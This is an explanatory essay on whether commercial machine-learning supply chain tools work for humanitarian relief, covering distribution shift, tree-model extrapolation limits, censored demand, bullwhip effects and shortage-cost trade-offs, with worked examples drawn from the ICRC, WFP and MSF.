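# Do AI supply chain tools built for commerce work in pandemics and natural disasters?

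## What do commercial supply chain tools do, and how does emergency supply differ?

A supply chain is the sequence of organisations, warehouses and vehicles that brings a product from its maker to the person who uses it. Companies manage theirs with software that forecasts how much customers will buy, sets stock levels, places orders and plans deliveries. Much of this software now uses machine learning, which bases predictions on patterns in past data instead of rules a person wrote. Large retailers have plenty of this data, most of it from ordinary weeks.

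Humanitarian organisations bring food, medicine and shelter to people caught in wars, disasters and epidemics. They face decisions about stock and transport similar to those companies face, and they have begun to borrow the same methods. Besiou and Van Wassenhove (2020), in *Humanitarian Operations*, put supply chain spending at about 75% of the funds that go to disaster response. Whether a commercial tool works as well in an emergency depends on what it does and which of its inputs are still available.

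### One product in a commercial system

When a pharmacy chain sells a box of ibuprofen, it records the date, shop, price and quantity. From these records, a forecasting model might estimate that one shop will sell 100 boxes a week, with a typical error of 20 boxes (both numbers are invented). The model may also use promotions, weather and the season. Advanced models draw on hundreds of such variables, according to *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement by researchers and practitioners.

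The chain then needs a stock target. A common rule is to order, at fixed intervals, enough to bring the stock on the shelf and on its way up to a set level. If the shop orders weekly and delivery takes two weeks, that level has to cover three weeks of sales:

target = 3 × 100 + 1.645 × 20 × √3 ≈ 357 boxes

The first term is expected sales. The second is safety stock, which is extra stock held in case demand exceeds the forecast. The multiplier 1.645 gives a 95% chance of not running out if forecast errors follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week. With 180 boxes on the shelf and 60 on the way, the shop needs 117 more. The wholesaler ships cases of 24, so the shop orders five cases. A routing program combines this order with those of other shops and picks a truck and a sequence of stops.

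Many firms use an optimiser for the later steps. This is a program that searches for the cheapest or most profitable set of decisions within limits such as truck capacity. If the forecast for all shops is 1,200 boxes and the warehouse holds 1,000, the firm needs more than the forecast to decide which shops should go short. An optimiser can work that out once someone has specified the goal.

Better forecasts do not always produce better decisions, as Cohen and colleagues stress. If a product ships in cases of 24, it makes no difference whether predicted demand is 63.5 units or 65.3. In other situations, a small forecast error can lead the optimiser to a very different plan, because many choices, such as whether to send a truck, are all-or-nothing.

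### Forecasting methods and how to test them

The oldest forecasting methods are averages and other statistical formulas. A moving average predicts next month's sales as the mean of the last few months. Exponential smoothing gives recent months more weight, and ARIMA models predict sales from recent sales and recent forecast errors. Forecasters usually fit these methods to one product at a time.

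Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions (is there a promotion? is it December?) and assigns a number to each outcome. Boosting adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. One such model can cover thousands of products at once, so a product with a short history benefits from patterns in the others. LightGBM is a widely used version. *Forecasting Long-term Food Demand in Humanitarian Logistics* (Lindell, 2025) reports that the top five teams in M5, a well-known contest in forecasting retail sales, all used it.

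Neural networks pass data through layers of adjustable weights. They can represent more complex patterns than boosted trees, but they generally take longer to develop and need more computing. Pretrained forecasting models, also called time series foundation models, are mostly large neural networks already trained on very many time series. The user supplies a new series and gets a forecast without retraining the model.

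Cohen and colleagues cite work in which machine learning did not consistently outperform classical statistics, and they ask whether modest gains justify the cost.

- A **baseline** is a simple method that the complex one has to beat. If the average of the last six months misses pharmacy sales by 20 boxes a week and a neural network misses by 19, the network has earned one box.
- A **backtest** replays the past. The tester gives the model data up to the end of March, compares its April forecast with what happened, then adds April's data and repeats the exercise for May. Nothing recorded after the forecast date may leak in, including corrections that reached head office later.
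- A **quantile forecast** gives a level that demand will stay below with a stated probability. If the 90% forecast is 126 boxes, sales should exceed 126 in about one week out of ten. A planner who fears running out needs this figure more than the average.

### The same product in relief

*Humanitarian Supply Chains and Inventory Management* (Thakur-Weigold, Tilson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) plans supplies such as ibuprofen for clinics in South Sudan. It is a teaching case based on a real project, with some facts and data altered, so it is better evidence for how the planning works than for any particular number. The ICRC regularly supplies 177 medical items, from painkillers to surgical instruments, through warehouses in Geneva and Nairobi, then through national warehouses in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Local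 health authorities and other providers run the clinics.

Emergency relief produces no sales data to forecast from, because donors pay for the goods that patients receive. Iana Shaheen, a supply chain researcher at the University of Arkansas, told Supply Chain Management Review (2024) that in commerce goods move towards the customer and money moves back, whereas in relief both move towards the affected area. Customers who don't want a product stop buying it, so forecasters can see demand fall, but recipients of free goods can't signal this way. Shaheen's example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. Companies flew in bottled water that then could not get past damaged roads and bridges. The island still had running water, though it was unsafe to drink, and filters would have been more useful and easier to move.

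The ICRC has orders instead of sales data. A health coordinator in each country works out what the clinics need and enters a request. The planners cannot see how much stock the clinics hold or how fast patients use it. Their software averages the last 12 months of orders and sets safety stock at three months of that average. Unlike the pharmacy's formula, this rule does not account for variability. If clinics order 100 boxes of one drug every month and 1,200 boxes of another once a year, both average 100 a month and get a safety stock of 300 boxes. That is more than enough for the steady drug and far too little for the erratic one. Adjusting safety stock for variability, a standard commercial technique, would clearly help here and needs no machine learning.

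Other commercial practices work less well in emergencies. A company with many outlets often keeps its reserve in one central warehouse and rushes goods out when a shop runs low. Thakur-Weigold and colleagues explain that the ICRC could not do this because the Geneva warehouse was already too small, and because goods stored farther away are more likely to be held at a border over import paperwork. Prepositioning, which means storing relief goods near a likely emergency before it happens, avoids some of that delay. But bringing unused stock back from Juba or Mogadishu is extremely expensive, and supplies that expire in a warehouse can damage relations with donors and reduce the organisation's future funding.

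Funding is also less closely tied to demand in emergency supply than in commerce. Donors often earmark gifts for particular programmes, and funding spikes after the first media coverage of an emergency, then tapers off. A commercial planner can usually expect revenue to rise with demand, while an aid planner may have more patients and a smaller budget in the same month. By its own description, the ICRC accordingly reviews finances alongside demand in its monthly planning.

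Emergency supply can also be limited by access. A routing program can plan around a closed road if someone has reported the closure, but governments may also refuse international help, as Besiou and Van Wassenhove point out, and in complex emergencies security comes before everything else. Even predictable obstacles can be severe. Lindell notes that eastern South Sudan is inaccessible in the rainy season, so food has to be in place well beforehand.

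### Need, demand and consumption

A shop's sales are a fair but imperfect guide to what its customers want. Relief planners need to distinguish three quantities. Need is what people require, demand is what they ask for, and consumption is what is recorded as handed out. Suppose 1,000 people around a clinic need ibuprofen this month. Only 700 reach the clinic and ask for it, because the road is unsafe, and the clinic runs out after serving 500. Need is 1,000, demand is 700 and consumption is 500. The 200 people who asked and got nothing are censored demand, and a model fitted to the clinic's records would treat 500 as the total demand.

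Global aid plans can fall just as far short of need. The UN estimates that 234 million people currently need emergency assistance, and its 2027 appeal seeks $37 billion to reach 148 million of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, while as many as 266 million faced acute hunger in 2025, according to allAfrica's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026). The WFP plan and the hunger figure cover different years, and other agencies also feed people, so the difference between the two numbers is not the number of people who will go without food.

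Lindell worked with the WFP to predict its "handovers", the tonnes of food that the agency passes to the local and international partners who distribute it. Country offices plan these amounts by starting from assessed needs and cutting them to fit expected funding and practical limits. Lindell describes current needs as generally well known and funding as the volatile part. Even a perfect forecast of handovers would therefore show how much food the WFP will move, which is useful for buying and storing grain, but not how much food people need.

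Some systems do forecast need. *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* describes Foresight, which the Danish Refugee Council has used since early 2020 to predict how many people will have to leave their homes because of conflict and other pressures. But need is hard to measure. Assessments draw on sources ranging from interviews to aerial images, their methods are loosely standardised, and data on crises are often incomplete or hard to find, according to *Natural language processing for humanitarian action*. An agency that forecasts need may never get a firm figure to check its forecast against, whereas a retailer can compare last week's forecast with its sales.

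### Different kinds of emergency

Sudden-onset emergencies, such as earthquakes, begin within hours or days. Need rises sharply before anyone has measured it, and local records no longer match conditions. Supply can fall at the same time. *FoodRL* (2025), a study of donation forecasting, reports that after hurricanes in the south-eastern United States, requests to food banks spike while donated food often drops. Any one place has had few comparable events, so there is little data for backtesting. For the largest surges, Lindell cites researchers who recommend planning for several scenarios rather than extrapolating from past data.

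Protracted emergencies, such as long conflicts, leave longer records than sudden ones. Lindell had monthly WFP figures for 80 countries from 2018 onwards, which is enough to train a model and test it properly. But a coup or a new offensive can cause a sudden emergency within a protracted one, and an average error over many quiet months may hide a large error in the month it starts.

Routine health supply in poor countries, the regular flow of products such as vaccines and contraceptives to clinics, differs from both commercial and emergency supply. It has its own forecasting literature, including the recent *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025). Incomplete records, empty shelves and donor funding make it resemble relief work, but it can take place without an emergency. Good results in routine supply are evidence that a method copes with poor records, but only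 weak evidence that it copes with a sudden jump in demand.

Commercial firms that serve customers through a disaster have roughly the opposite mix. A supermarket in a hurricane's path faces the jump in demand, but it keeps its tills, suppliers and paying customers. Pandemics span all these categories. They arrive fast, last for years and hit many countries at once, so hospitals, shops and aid agencies compete for the same goods.

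There is little research on forecasting for humanitarian operations. Altay and Narayanan (2022), in *Forecasting in humanitarian operations*, searched four academic databases and found only 38 papers published between 1990 and 2018. Lindell later found that almost all the available work dealt with short-term predictions after disasters, and found no study that proposed a model for long-term humanitarian demand.

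### Three meanings of transfer

An agency that adopts a commercial tool may be doing any of three things, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the others.

A relief agency can reuse a commercial method by retraining it on its own data. Lindell did this by fitting LightGBM to the WFP's records. The retrained model kept the algorithm's way of finding patterns but nothing it had learned from shoppers. The habits of the people who use the algorithm also carry over, and these can still mislead. Besiou and Van Wassenhove reviewed three special issues of operations journals on humanitarian work and found that the papers tended to treat traditional problems, such as inventory and routing, without much regard for the disaster setting.

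Reusing a trained model, for instance by giving a pretrained forecaster a clinic's order history, is attractive where records are short, because the model has already learned patterns from other data. But those patterns may be wrong for the clinic if its data differ from the data the model learned from, a problem called distribution shift.

An agency can instead buy a finished product, and with it the vendor's data fields, approval steps, assumptions about who pays for what, and any built-in forecasting model. Aid organisations have long experience of this with enterprise resource planning systems, the general business software that tracks orders, stock and money. Besiou and Van Wassenhove report that field staff found these systems inflexible, heavy to use and unfit for their needs, and that organisations including Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) turned to custom-made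 systems. The software may have had these problems even though its calculations were sound.

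## Why can a model trained on ordinary trading fail in an emergency?

A forecasting model can work well for years and then fail within a week of a flood or an outbreak, even though nobody has changed its code. The causes may lie in the algorithm, the records people feed it, or the ordering rules around it, and fixing one may do nothing for the others.

### Distribution shift

Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as last week's sales, the price and the weather, and y for the demand that follows. The training data come from a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and demand. It has two factors:

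P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each set of inputs occurs. A forecasting model tries to learn P(y|x), the probability of each level of demand given those inputs. Distribution shift can change either factor.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a pharmacy sells about 100 boxes of ibuprofen in a mild week and 130 in a cold one, and one week in twenty is cold. In a harsh winter, half the weeks may be cold, but if the pharmacy still sells 130 boxes in a cold week, the relationship between weather and sales, P(y|x), is the same as before. The forecasts may be rough because the model was trained on few cold weeks, and data from more cold weeks will improve them.

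Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and demand. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a shop where warm weather reliably raised ice cream sales until a competitor with aggressive prices arrived. In an emergency, the pharmacy might sell 400 boxes in a cold week at the usual price because the clinic next door has closed. Adding more of the old records would only reinforce the model's forecast of 130. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), any remedy for concept shift has to include further learning after the change, for example from new cases with known outcomes.

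Adding a feature to the data might also help. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes such shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome). If the pharmacy's data had a column for whether the clinic was open, the relation between inputs and outcome might hold through the emergency, provided the data included a few earlier closures.

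Data from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) suggest that a change in conditions can harm forecasts more than violence does. Rotterdam School of Management (2017) describes a study of 11,486 records of medical supplies from 19 long-term MSF projects in eight countries. MSF's own forecasts were most accurate during armed conflict and got worse after the fighting stopped. The researchers theorize that peace changes the kinds of medical emergency, and sometimes the size and make-up of the population, which would mean that a long emergency can be easier to plan for than its end.

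The hardest case is an input that never occurred in the training data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given that input, is then arbitrary because the training data do not determine it. If the roads were open in every week on record, the records are equally consistent with demand halving or rising ninefold when a flood closes them. Ten more years of records with open roads would not show which is right. That requires outside information, such as records from a flood elsewhere or a planner's estimate of how many people will lose their homes and how much each will need.

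It can also be hard to tell afterwards which kind of shift made the model less accurate. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a way to estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. But the method can compare the old and new relations only for inputs that occur in both periods, and there may be few of those after a disaster.

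None of these shifts produces an error message, and Alam and colleagues point out that a model can keep issuing forecasts with unchanged confidence while its accuracy collapses. They report that their detection system caught 97.8% of shifts within 4.2 days in tests on data from the M5 retail contest, though four days is a long time after an earthquake. The researchers also added the shifts to the data themselves, including falls in demand of 20% to 40% but no sudden surge.

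### The limit on extrapolation

Suppose a shop has sold between 80 and 120 boxes every week for three years, and a flood then raises demand to 900 a week for four weeks. A decision tree trained on the shop's records from before the flood sorts past weeks into groups. It then predicts the average of whichever group the new week falls into, as *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) explains. Since the shop never sold more than 120 boxes in any of those past weeks, the tree can't predict more than 120 for a flood week.

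A very small tree might split only on whether last week's sales were above 110. If they were, it predicts 108, the average for weeks that followed such sales. If not, it predicts 98. After the first week of the flood, last week's sales are 900, so the forecast is 108, and it would be the same if they had been 9,000. A larger tree has more groups, but each forecast is still an average of sales between 80 and 120, so it can't be above 120.

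A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write its prediction as a weighted average of the values in the training data:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

A random forest's prediction is a weighted average of the values in its training data, so it can't fall below the lowest value or rise above the highest. This ceiling matters for corn yields in Iowa, which have tended to rise as seeds and farming methods improved. When Zhang and his co-authors forecast the 2015 yields, their random forest's error was about 10% larger than linear regression's. Linear regression can follow a trend past the highest value in the data.

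Gradient-boosted trees, such as LightGBM, add up their trees instead of averaging them, so this proof does not cover them. In practice they hit much the same ceiling. Beyond the last value at which a tree splits the data, its output is constant, and a sum of constants is constant too. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, checked 48 fitted models and found none with a forecast above the largest training value. When the ceiling holds, the forecast falls short of actual demand by a proportion of at least

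1 − 1/g

where g is actual demand divided by the largest training value. For the flooded shop, g is 900/120 = 7.5, so the forecast is at least 87% too low, a shortfall of 780 boxes or more. Islam and Mohammed measured large errors even just above the ceiling: 34% when g was 1.15, and 59% when it was 2.

Their models were trained on individual customers or products and then used to forecast the total for all of them. This differs from forecasting a surge in one product, but the same ceiling applies. A retailer's model usually learns from thousands of products together, so the ceiling is higher if another product has sold 900 boxes a week. The model could then in principle predict 900 for the flooded shop, but only if the shop's inputs resemble those of the product that sold 900.

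*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a similar failure outside retail. On the most stressed day in the data, one input reached 15.3, while its maximum in training was 7.5. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, did far worse on two of its targets than always forecasting the average would have. The paper recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely.

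However, a neural network can still fail if its data are not scaled. Islam and Mohammed tested DeepAR, a neural forecaster, with and without its usual scaling step, which divides each series by its own average. On simulated data, its errors were 4% to 9% with scaling. Without it, the forecasts fell almost to zero.

Scaling also helps trees. Martínez and Frías tested single trees on 23,000 yearly series, about three-quarters of which later moved outside their historical range. They measured error on a scale where 1 is the typical past error of a forecast that repeats the last value. The average error was 7.9 without scaling, 3.4 when the trees predicted the difference from the recent average, and 4.6 when they predicted the ratio to that average.

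These methods rely on recent values, so they help only after the rise has begun. The table below compares the small tree with a scaled model that has learned to predict sales equal to the average of the last four weeks. In this example, sales were exactly 100 in each of the four weeks before the flood, and the shop's records show all the demand.

| Week | Demand | Forecast of the small tree | Forecast of the scaled model |
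|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 98 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 108 | 300 |
| 3 | 900 | 108 | 500 |
| 4 | 900 | 108 | 700 |
| 5 | 100 | 108 | 900 |
| 6 | 100 | 98 | 700 |
| 7 | 100 | 98 | 500 |
| 8 | 100 | 98 | 300 |
| 9 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The scaled model is hardly better than the tree in week 1, and it reaches 900 just as demand returns to normal.

Some methods remove the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues add a linear regression to the forest, and *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses trees to set the parameters of another forecasting model. But sales before a flood contain no sign of it, so neither method can predict the first week from sales alone. The model also needs a feature such as a river-level warning, and past cases that show what follows such a warning. Without those cases, a planner has to enter an estimate by hand.

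### Forgetting unusual events

Unusual events are rare in sales records, and companies sometimes remove the few there are. According to Walmart's *Decking the aisles with data*, the company's inventory system can "forget" anomalies, such as a once-in-a-lifetime snowstorm in Florida, so that they do not distort later plans. Which events count as anomalies depends on the place. In Retail Brew's *Walmart taps inventory management system to predict demand ahead of holidays*, Parvez Musani, a senior vice-president at Walmart Global Tech, says the system should probably forget a snowstorm in Arizona, but forecasts for New York should allow for snow.

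Leaving out an unusual week is sensible for a shop. Suppose a shop has sales records for 104 weeks. In 103 of them, sales average 100 boxes with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and in the other, a storm week, the shop sells 900. If the shop leaves out the storm week, the bell-curve rule used for the pharmacy gives a stock level of about 116 boxes for a 95% chance of getting through a week. If it keeps the storm week, the average rises to 108, the standard deviation to 79 and the stock level to 237. The shop would hold twice as much stock all year and would still run out in the next storm.

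For a relief planner, that storm week may be the most valuable one in the data, because it could be the only record of how fast demand rose, which products sold first and how long the surge lasted. Events that are rare at any one store can also be common across a large chain. If each of Walmart's 4,700 stores had a severe event once in 50 years, the chain would average 94 of them a year. These would be clustered, since one storm hits many stores, but an agency that responds to all of them can hardly treat them as noise.

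Removing outliers can also make forecasts look more certain than they are. *Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources* (2020) notes that correcting severe outliers often improves a forecast. But if the outliers are not severe, correcting them can make the historical data look smoother than they were and narrow the confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value. A planner who sets relief stocks by the 90% quantile forecast would then store too little.

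This failure is fairly easy to repair if the company has kept the original data. Putting the storm week back into the average would return it to 237 boxes, which is too many for a normal week and too few for a storm. It would be more useful to keep unusual weeks in a separate file, with their cause, place and severity, and to pool them across sites so that planners can build scenarios from them. People have to do some of this labelling, because a storm, a promotion and a typing error can all produce the same sales figure.

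### Stockouts that look like falling demand

Even uncleaned records of an emergency can mislead, because they leave out demand that went unmet, known as censored demand. Suppose a clinic normally hands out 100 boxes a week. A flood doubles demand to 200 but damages the road, so the clinic receives, hands out and records only 60 boxes a week. After four such weeks, a model that averages the last four weeks forecasts 60, which is 40% below normal even though demand has doubled. If the road then reopens and the clinic orders 60 boxes, it will hand out 60 again, and the new record will seem to confirm the forecast. Safety stock would let the recorded figures rise again, but only slowly.

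Commercial data have the same flaw. *Approaching sales forecasting using recurrent neural networks and transformers* (Vallés-Pérez, Soria-Olivas and colleagues, 2022) uses records from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian supermarket company, which contain no stock levels. A day without sales could mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty. The researchers acknowledge that their models therefore predict the smaller of demand and stock. The M5 data have no stockout labels either, according to *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025). High accuracy on these datasets therefore shows that a model predicts sales well, but not necessarily demand.

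Wang and colleagues measured the resulting bias with hourly stock records for fresh food from 898 stores in China. Stockout rates were usually below 2% after the morning delivery and reached 26% by 8 p.m. Deep discounts made stockouts more likely, so demand data tended to be missing when demand was high. A neural network trained on the raw sales data underestimated demand by 7.4% overall and by 11.5% for high-selling products.

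The researchers then estimated the missing sales from hours when the product was in stock, and retrained the network on the completed records. With their best estimation method, the overall bias fell to 0.6%. This works because a shop that has no strawberries at 4 p.m. today had some at 4 p.m. on many other days. A clinic that was short of stock in every week of a flood has no comparable weeks with enough stock, so estimating its missing demand means extrapolating again.

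More records of the same kind would not help the clinic, but it would help if staff also noted when stock ran out and how many people left with nothing. In the MSF study, 22% of medical items ran out at some point in the year. MSF's system recorded when items ran out and how much was consumed, but not how much people had asked for. An MSF pharmacy adviser told Rotterdam School of Management that even the consumption figures were hard to collect, because staff in many places have poor literacy and numeracy. A count of people turned away would also miss anyone who could not reach the clinic, so it would measure demand but not need.

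### Delay and overshoot

In the flood example, the scaled forecast peaked a week after the surge ended. Ordering rules can turn a delay like this into surplus stock.

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 boxes a week, then sells 300 in one week of panic buying. It forecasts sales with a four-week average and aims to have three weeks of forecast sales on the shelf or on the way, plus a fixed reserve big enough for the rush. After the panic, the forecast rises from 100 to 150, which raises the stock target by 150. The shop therefore orders 450 boxes, 300 to replace what it sold and 150 to reach the new target. They arrive two weeks later, when sales are back to 100, or lower if customers are using up what they hoarded.

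If the wholesaler follows the same rule, it responds to the order for 450 boxes by ordering 713 from the manufacturer. In this example, each stage multiplies the surge by 1.75. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect and measure it as the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand. The review article *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) reports that topping stock up to a target always produces the effect when forecasts use moving averages or exponential smoothing, whatever the demand pattern or delivery time.

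Machine learning does not necessarily help. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) argues that standard retail models produce forecasts that are more volatile than necessary because they fail to separate passing shocks from lasting changes. Retraining a model on data from weeks of panic buying can build this error into it.

In *Model retraining and information sharing in a supply chain* (2021), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari simulated five firms in a line. To isolate the effect of retraining, they used an ordering rule that does not amplify demand by itself. Each firm fitted its own model to the orders it received and retrained it when recent orders no longer matched. When the firms used only short stretches of data, they retrained too often, and stocks became extremely high at the firms furthest from the customer. The second and third firms in the line also adapted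 late to real increases in demand.

When all five firms used the retailer's model instead, their stock levels were the same and they lost far fewer sales. The simulation left out delivery times. Ezaki and colleagues expect that variable delivery times, which are common in disasters, would make a real supply chain even less stable.

In the first week of a surge in sales, a longer sales history cannot show whether the surge will last. Counting the buyers might help. If three times as many customers as usual are buying, there may be a new need, but if the usual number are buying three times as much, it looks like hoarding. Planners can also cap orders, or mark the panic weeks in the data before retraining the model.

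But people also order too much. At MSF, both the field teams and the planners in Amsterdam added safety stock to the same orders, which left stocks unnecessarily high, and 38% of medical items were at risk of expiring. Projects usually ordered only every four to six months, so any correction had to wait for the next order.

### Inputs that fail with the disaster

A tool can also have an accurate forecast of demand and still order the wrong amount, because a disaster has changed something else it relies on. The pharmacy's stock target of 357 boxes assumed that delivery takes two weeks. If a bridge collapses and delivery takes six, weekly orders have to cover seven weeks of sales:

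target = 7 × 100 + 1.645 × 20 × √7 ≈ 787 boxes

The target has more than doubled, although demand has not changed. If the delivery time also varies, with a standard deviation of two weeks, the usual formula for uncertain delivery times raises the target to about 1,040.

The machine-learning models that some companies use to predict late deliveries can also fail when applied to a different supply chain. In *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain*, Hao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one model on order records from one supply chain and applied it unchanged to three others. One measure was the chance that the model rates a late delivery as riskier than a punctual one, so guessing scores 50%. The model scored 51% on Brazilian online orders, 49% on a large on-demand delivery service and 66% on shipments for USAID, then the US government's aid agency. Adapting the model to the USAID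 data raised the USAID score to 90%. In a sudden emergency, though, the data needed for ordinary retraining come late, because nobody knows how late an order will be until it arrives.

Data feeds can also fail. *TabFSBench* (2025) gives the example of a traffic management system. Extreme weather may change the traffic, which is a distribution shift, but the monitoring equipment may also break down, leaving an input missing altogether. Walmart's system uses sales, online searches, page views and weather patterns, and a long power cut could interrupt several of these at once. If the software fills a gap in the sales feed, the filled values can be mistaken for real data. Zeros would make demand seem to have collapsed, while repeating the last value would make the week seem ordinary.

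When a data feed stops updating, training the model on more historical data will not replace the missing information. Engineers can limit the damage by recording when each input was last updated, training the model with some inputs missing, and switching to a simpler rule when too many inputs are out of date. For roads and delivery times, the best source may be a driver or a warehouse manager. The tool then needs a place for them to enter what they know, and it has to use that entry instead of the historical average.

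## Is an accurate forecast enough when a shortage can cost lives?

Even with a forecast that gives the right probability for every level of demand, a clinic's planner has to decide how much to stock. Stocking for average demand would leave the clinic short about half the time, and covering every conceivable month would take an unlimited amount. The right level depends on how bad a shortage is compared with a surplus, which no demand forecast can show. Commercial software usually bases this comparison on prices or a service target, and a clinic that uses the software may end up weighing shortages against surpluses the same way.

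### The newsvendor rule

The standard solution is called the newsvendor model, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. Let Cu be the cost of being one unit short, Co the cost of one unit left over, and F(q) the probability that demand is at most q units.

Suppose the seller has q units and considers buying one more. With probability 1 − F(q), demand exceeds q and the extra unit avoids a cost of Cu. With probability F(q), nobody wants it and it costs Co. Buying it makes sense as long as

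Cu × (1 − F(q)) > Co × F(q)

As q rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The best stock level is where they are equal:

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

The seller should therefore stock up to the quantile forecast for that probability.

Suppose a pharmacy buys an antibiotic for $1 a box, sells it for $5 and cannot return unsold boxes. It loses $4 of profit for each box it is short and $1 for each box left over, so it should stock enough to meet demand in 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of months. If monthly demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 boxes and a standard deviation of 20, the pharmacy should stock 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 boxes.

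A clinic faces the same demand, but a patient who leaves without the antibiotic may die. If its planners consider a missing box 99 times as bad as a leftover one, they need to stock the 99% quantile of demand, which is 100 + 2.33 × 20, or about 147 boxes.

The table below compares these two stock levels with a third, the level the pharmacy's rule would give if a better forecast halved the standard deviation. Costs are monthly averages, measured in leftover boxes and calculated from unrounded stock levels.

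| | 80% quantile | 99% quantile | 80% quantile, better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 117 | 147 | 108 |
| Chance of running out | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Average shortfall | 2.2 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Average left over | 19 | 47 | 10 |
| Cost if a shortage is 4 times as bad | 28 | 47 | 14 |
| Cost if a shortage is 99 times as bad | 240 | 53 | 120 |

The pharmacy's rule costs the clinic 4.5 times as much as the right one. Doubling the forecast's accuracy would halve that cost, but correcting the ratio would cut it by more than three-quarters. With the wrong ratio, the clinic would still run out in one month in five, however accurate the forecast, because the rule aims to meet demand in only 80% of months.

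A wrong ratio is easy to miss because the software may never display it. A 95% service target, like the one behind the pharmacy's 357 boxes of ibuprofen, implies a ratio of 19 to 1, meaning that a missing box is counted as 19 times as bad as a leftover one. A program that measures shortages by lost profit would do even worse in relief, because the clinic loses money on every box it gives away and the most profitable stock level is zero. Some researchers, as in a project in Sierra Leone, train models on the quality of the resulting decisions instead of on forecast error, but someone still has to specify how bad each shortage or surplus is.

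The rule also simplifies by treating each month separately. Medicine left over in May can often be used in June, so a surplus may cost only storage and the risk of expiry, not the whole purchase price. Anaya-Arenas, Ruiz and Renaud (2016) argue that relief distribution needs models covering several periods, because people may move after a disaster and demand can change quickly.

### The quantile with the least data

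The more harm a shortage would do, the higher the quantile of demand planners have to estimate, and the fewer records they have above it. Five years of monthly data contain 60 observations. On average, 12 lie above the 80% quantile, but only 0.6 lie above the 99% quantile. If the months are independent, there is a 55% chance that no observation lies above the 99% quantile.

The clinic's planner can still calculate 147 boxes from the mean and standard deviation, but that assumes demand follows a bell curve even in extreme months, which the records can't confirm. Suppose one month in fifty brings an outbreak, and demand exceeds 300 boxes in half of those months. The 80% quantile rises only from 117 boxes to 118, while the 99% quantile rises from 147 to 300. Yet five years of records have a 30% chance of including no outbreak.

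Using those records would do much more harm at a clinic than at a pharmacy. Upper quantile forecasts have also been unstable on World Food Programme data. Pooling records from 50 clinics would give about 30 observations above the 99% quantile, but they might all come from one outbreak.

### Putting a cost on going without

The ratio of 99 to 1 was invented. Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, propose a better-founded measure called deprivation cost, an economic value for the suffering caused by lacking a good or service. They argue that relief planners should minimise social cost, the sum of deprivation and logistics costs. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, build deprivation cost into models for allocating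 and distributing supplies after a disaster.

In the newsvendor rule, every missing unit costs the same. Deprivation cost grows with the time a person goes without supplies, and researchers usually assume it grows faster and faster, since a fourth day without water is far worse than the first. Suppose the deprivation cost per person is t² after t days. Village A has been without water for one day and village B for three, and one truck can reach only one of them today. Another day's wait adds 2² − 1² = 3 per person in A and 4² − 3² = 7 in B. If each village has 100 people, the truck should go to B. A commercial optimiser with a fixed penalty for each missing unit would treat the villages the same and pick whichever was cheaper to reach.

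These costs are hard to measure. In *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues estimate them from the choices people make. In a typical study, people might choose between paying more for water now and paying less for water in two days. But poorer people can pay less, so an agency would have to correct for income to avoid putting a lower value on their suffering. People who are comfortable when they answer may also misjudge what they would choose after three days without water.

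Planners can avoid some of this by ranking their goals instead of putting a price on them. Zhan, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *The Allocation Method for Personal Protective Equipment*, set one target for people's losses and another for logistics costs, and give far more weight to meeting the first. Planners then don't have to decide exactly how much money a given amount of suffering is worth, but they still have to choose the targets.

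### The most people or the worst off

If village A had 300 people instead of 100, another day's wait would add 900 to the deprivation cost in A and 700 in B, so the truck should go to A. Minimising total deprivation cost favours people who have waited longest, but a large enough group with milder needs can outweigh them. Holguín-Veras and colleagues describe their aim as the greatest good for the greatest number. An agency that thinks nobody should be left behind also needs a rule, such as a minimum share for every area.

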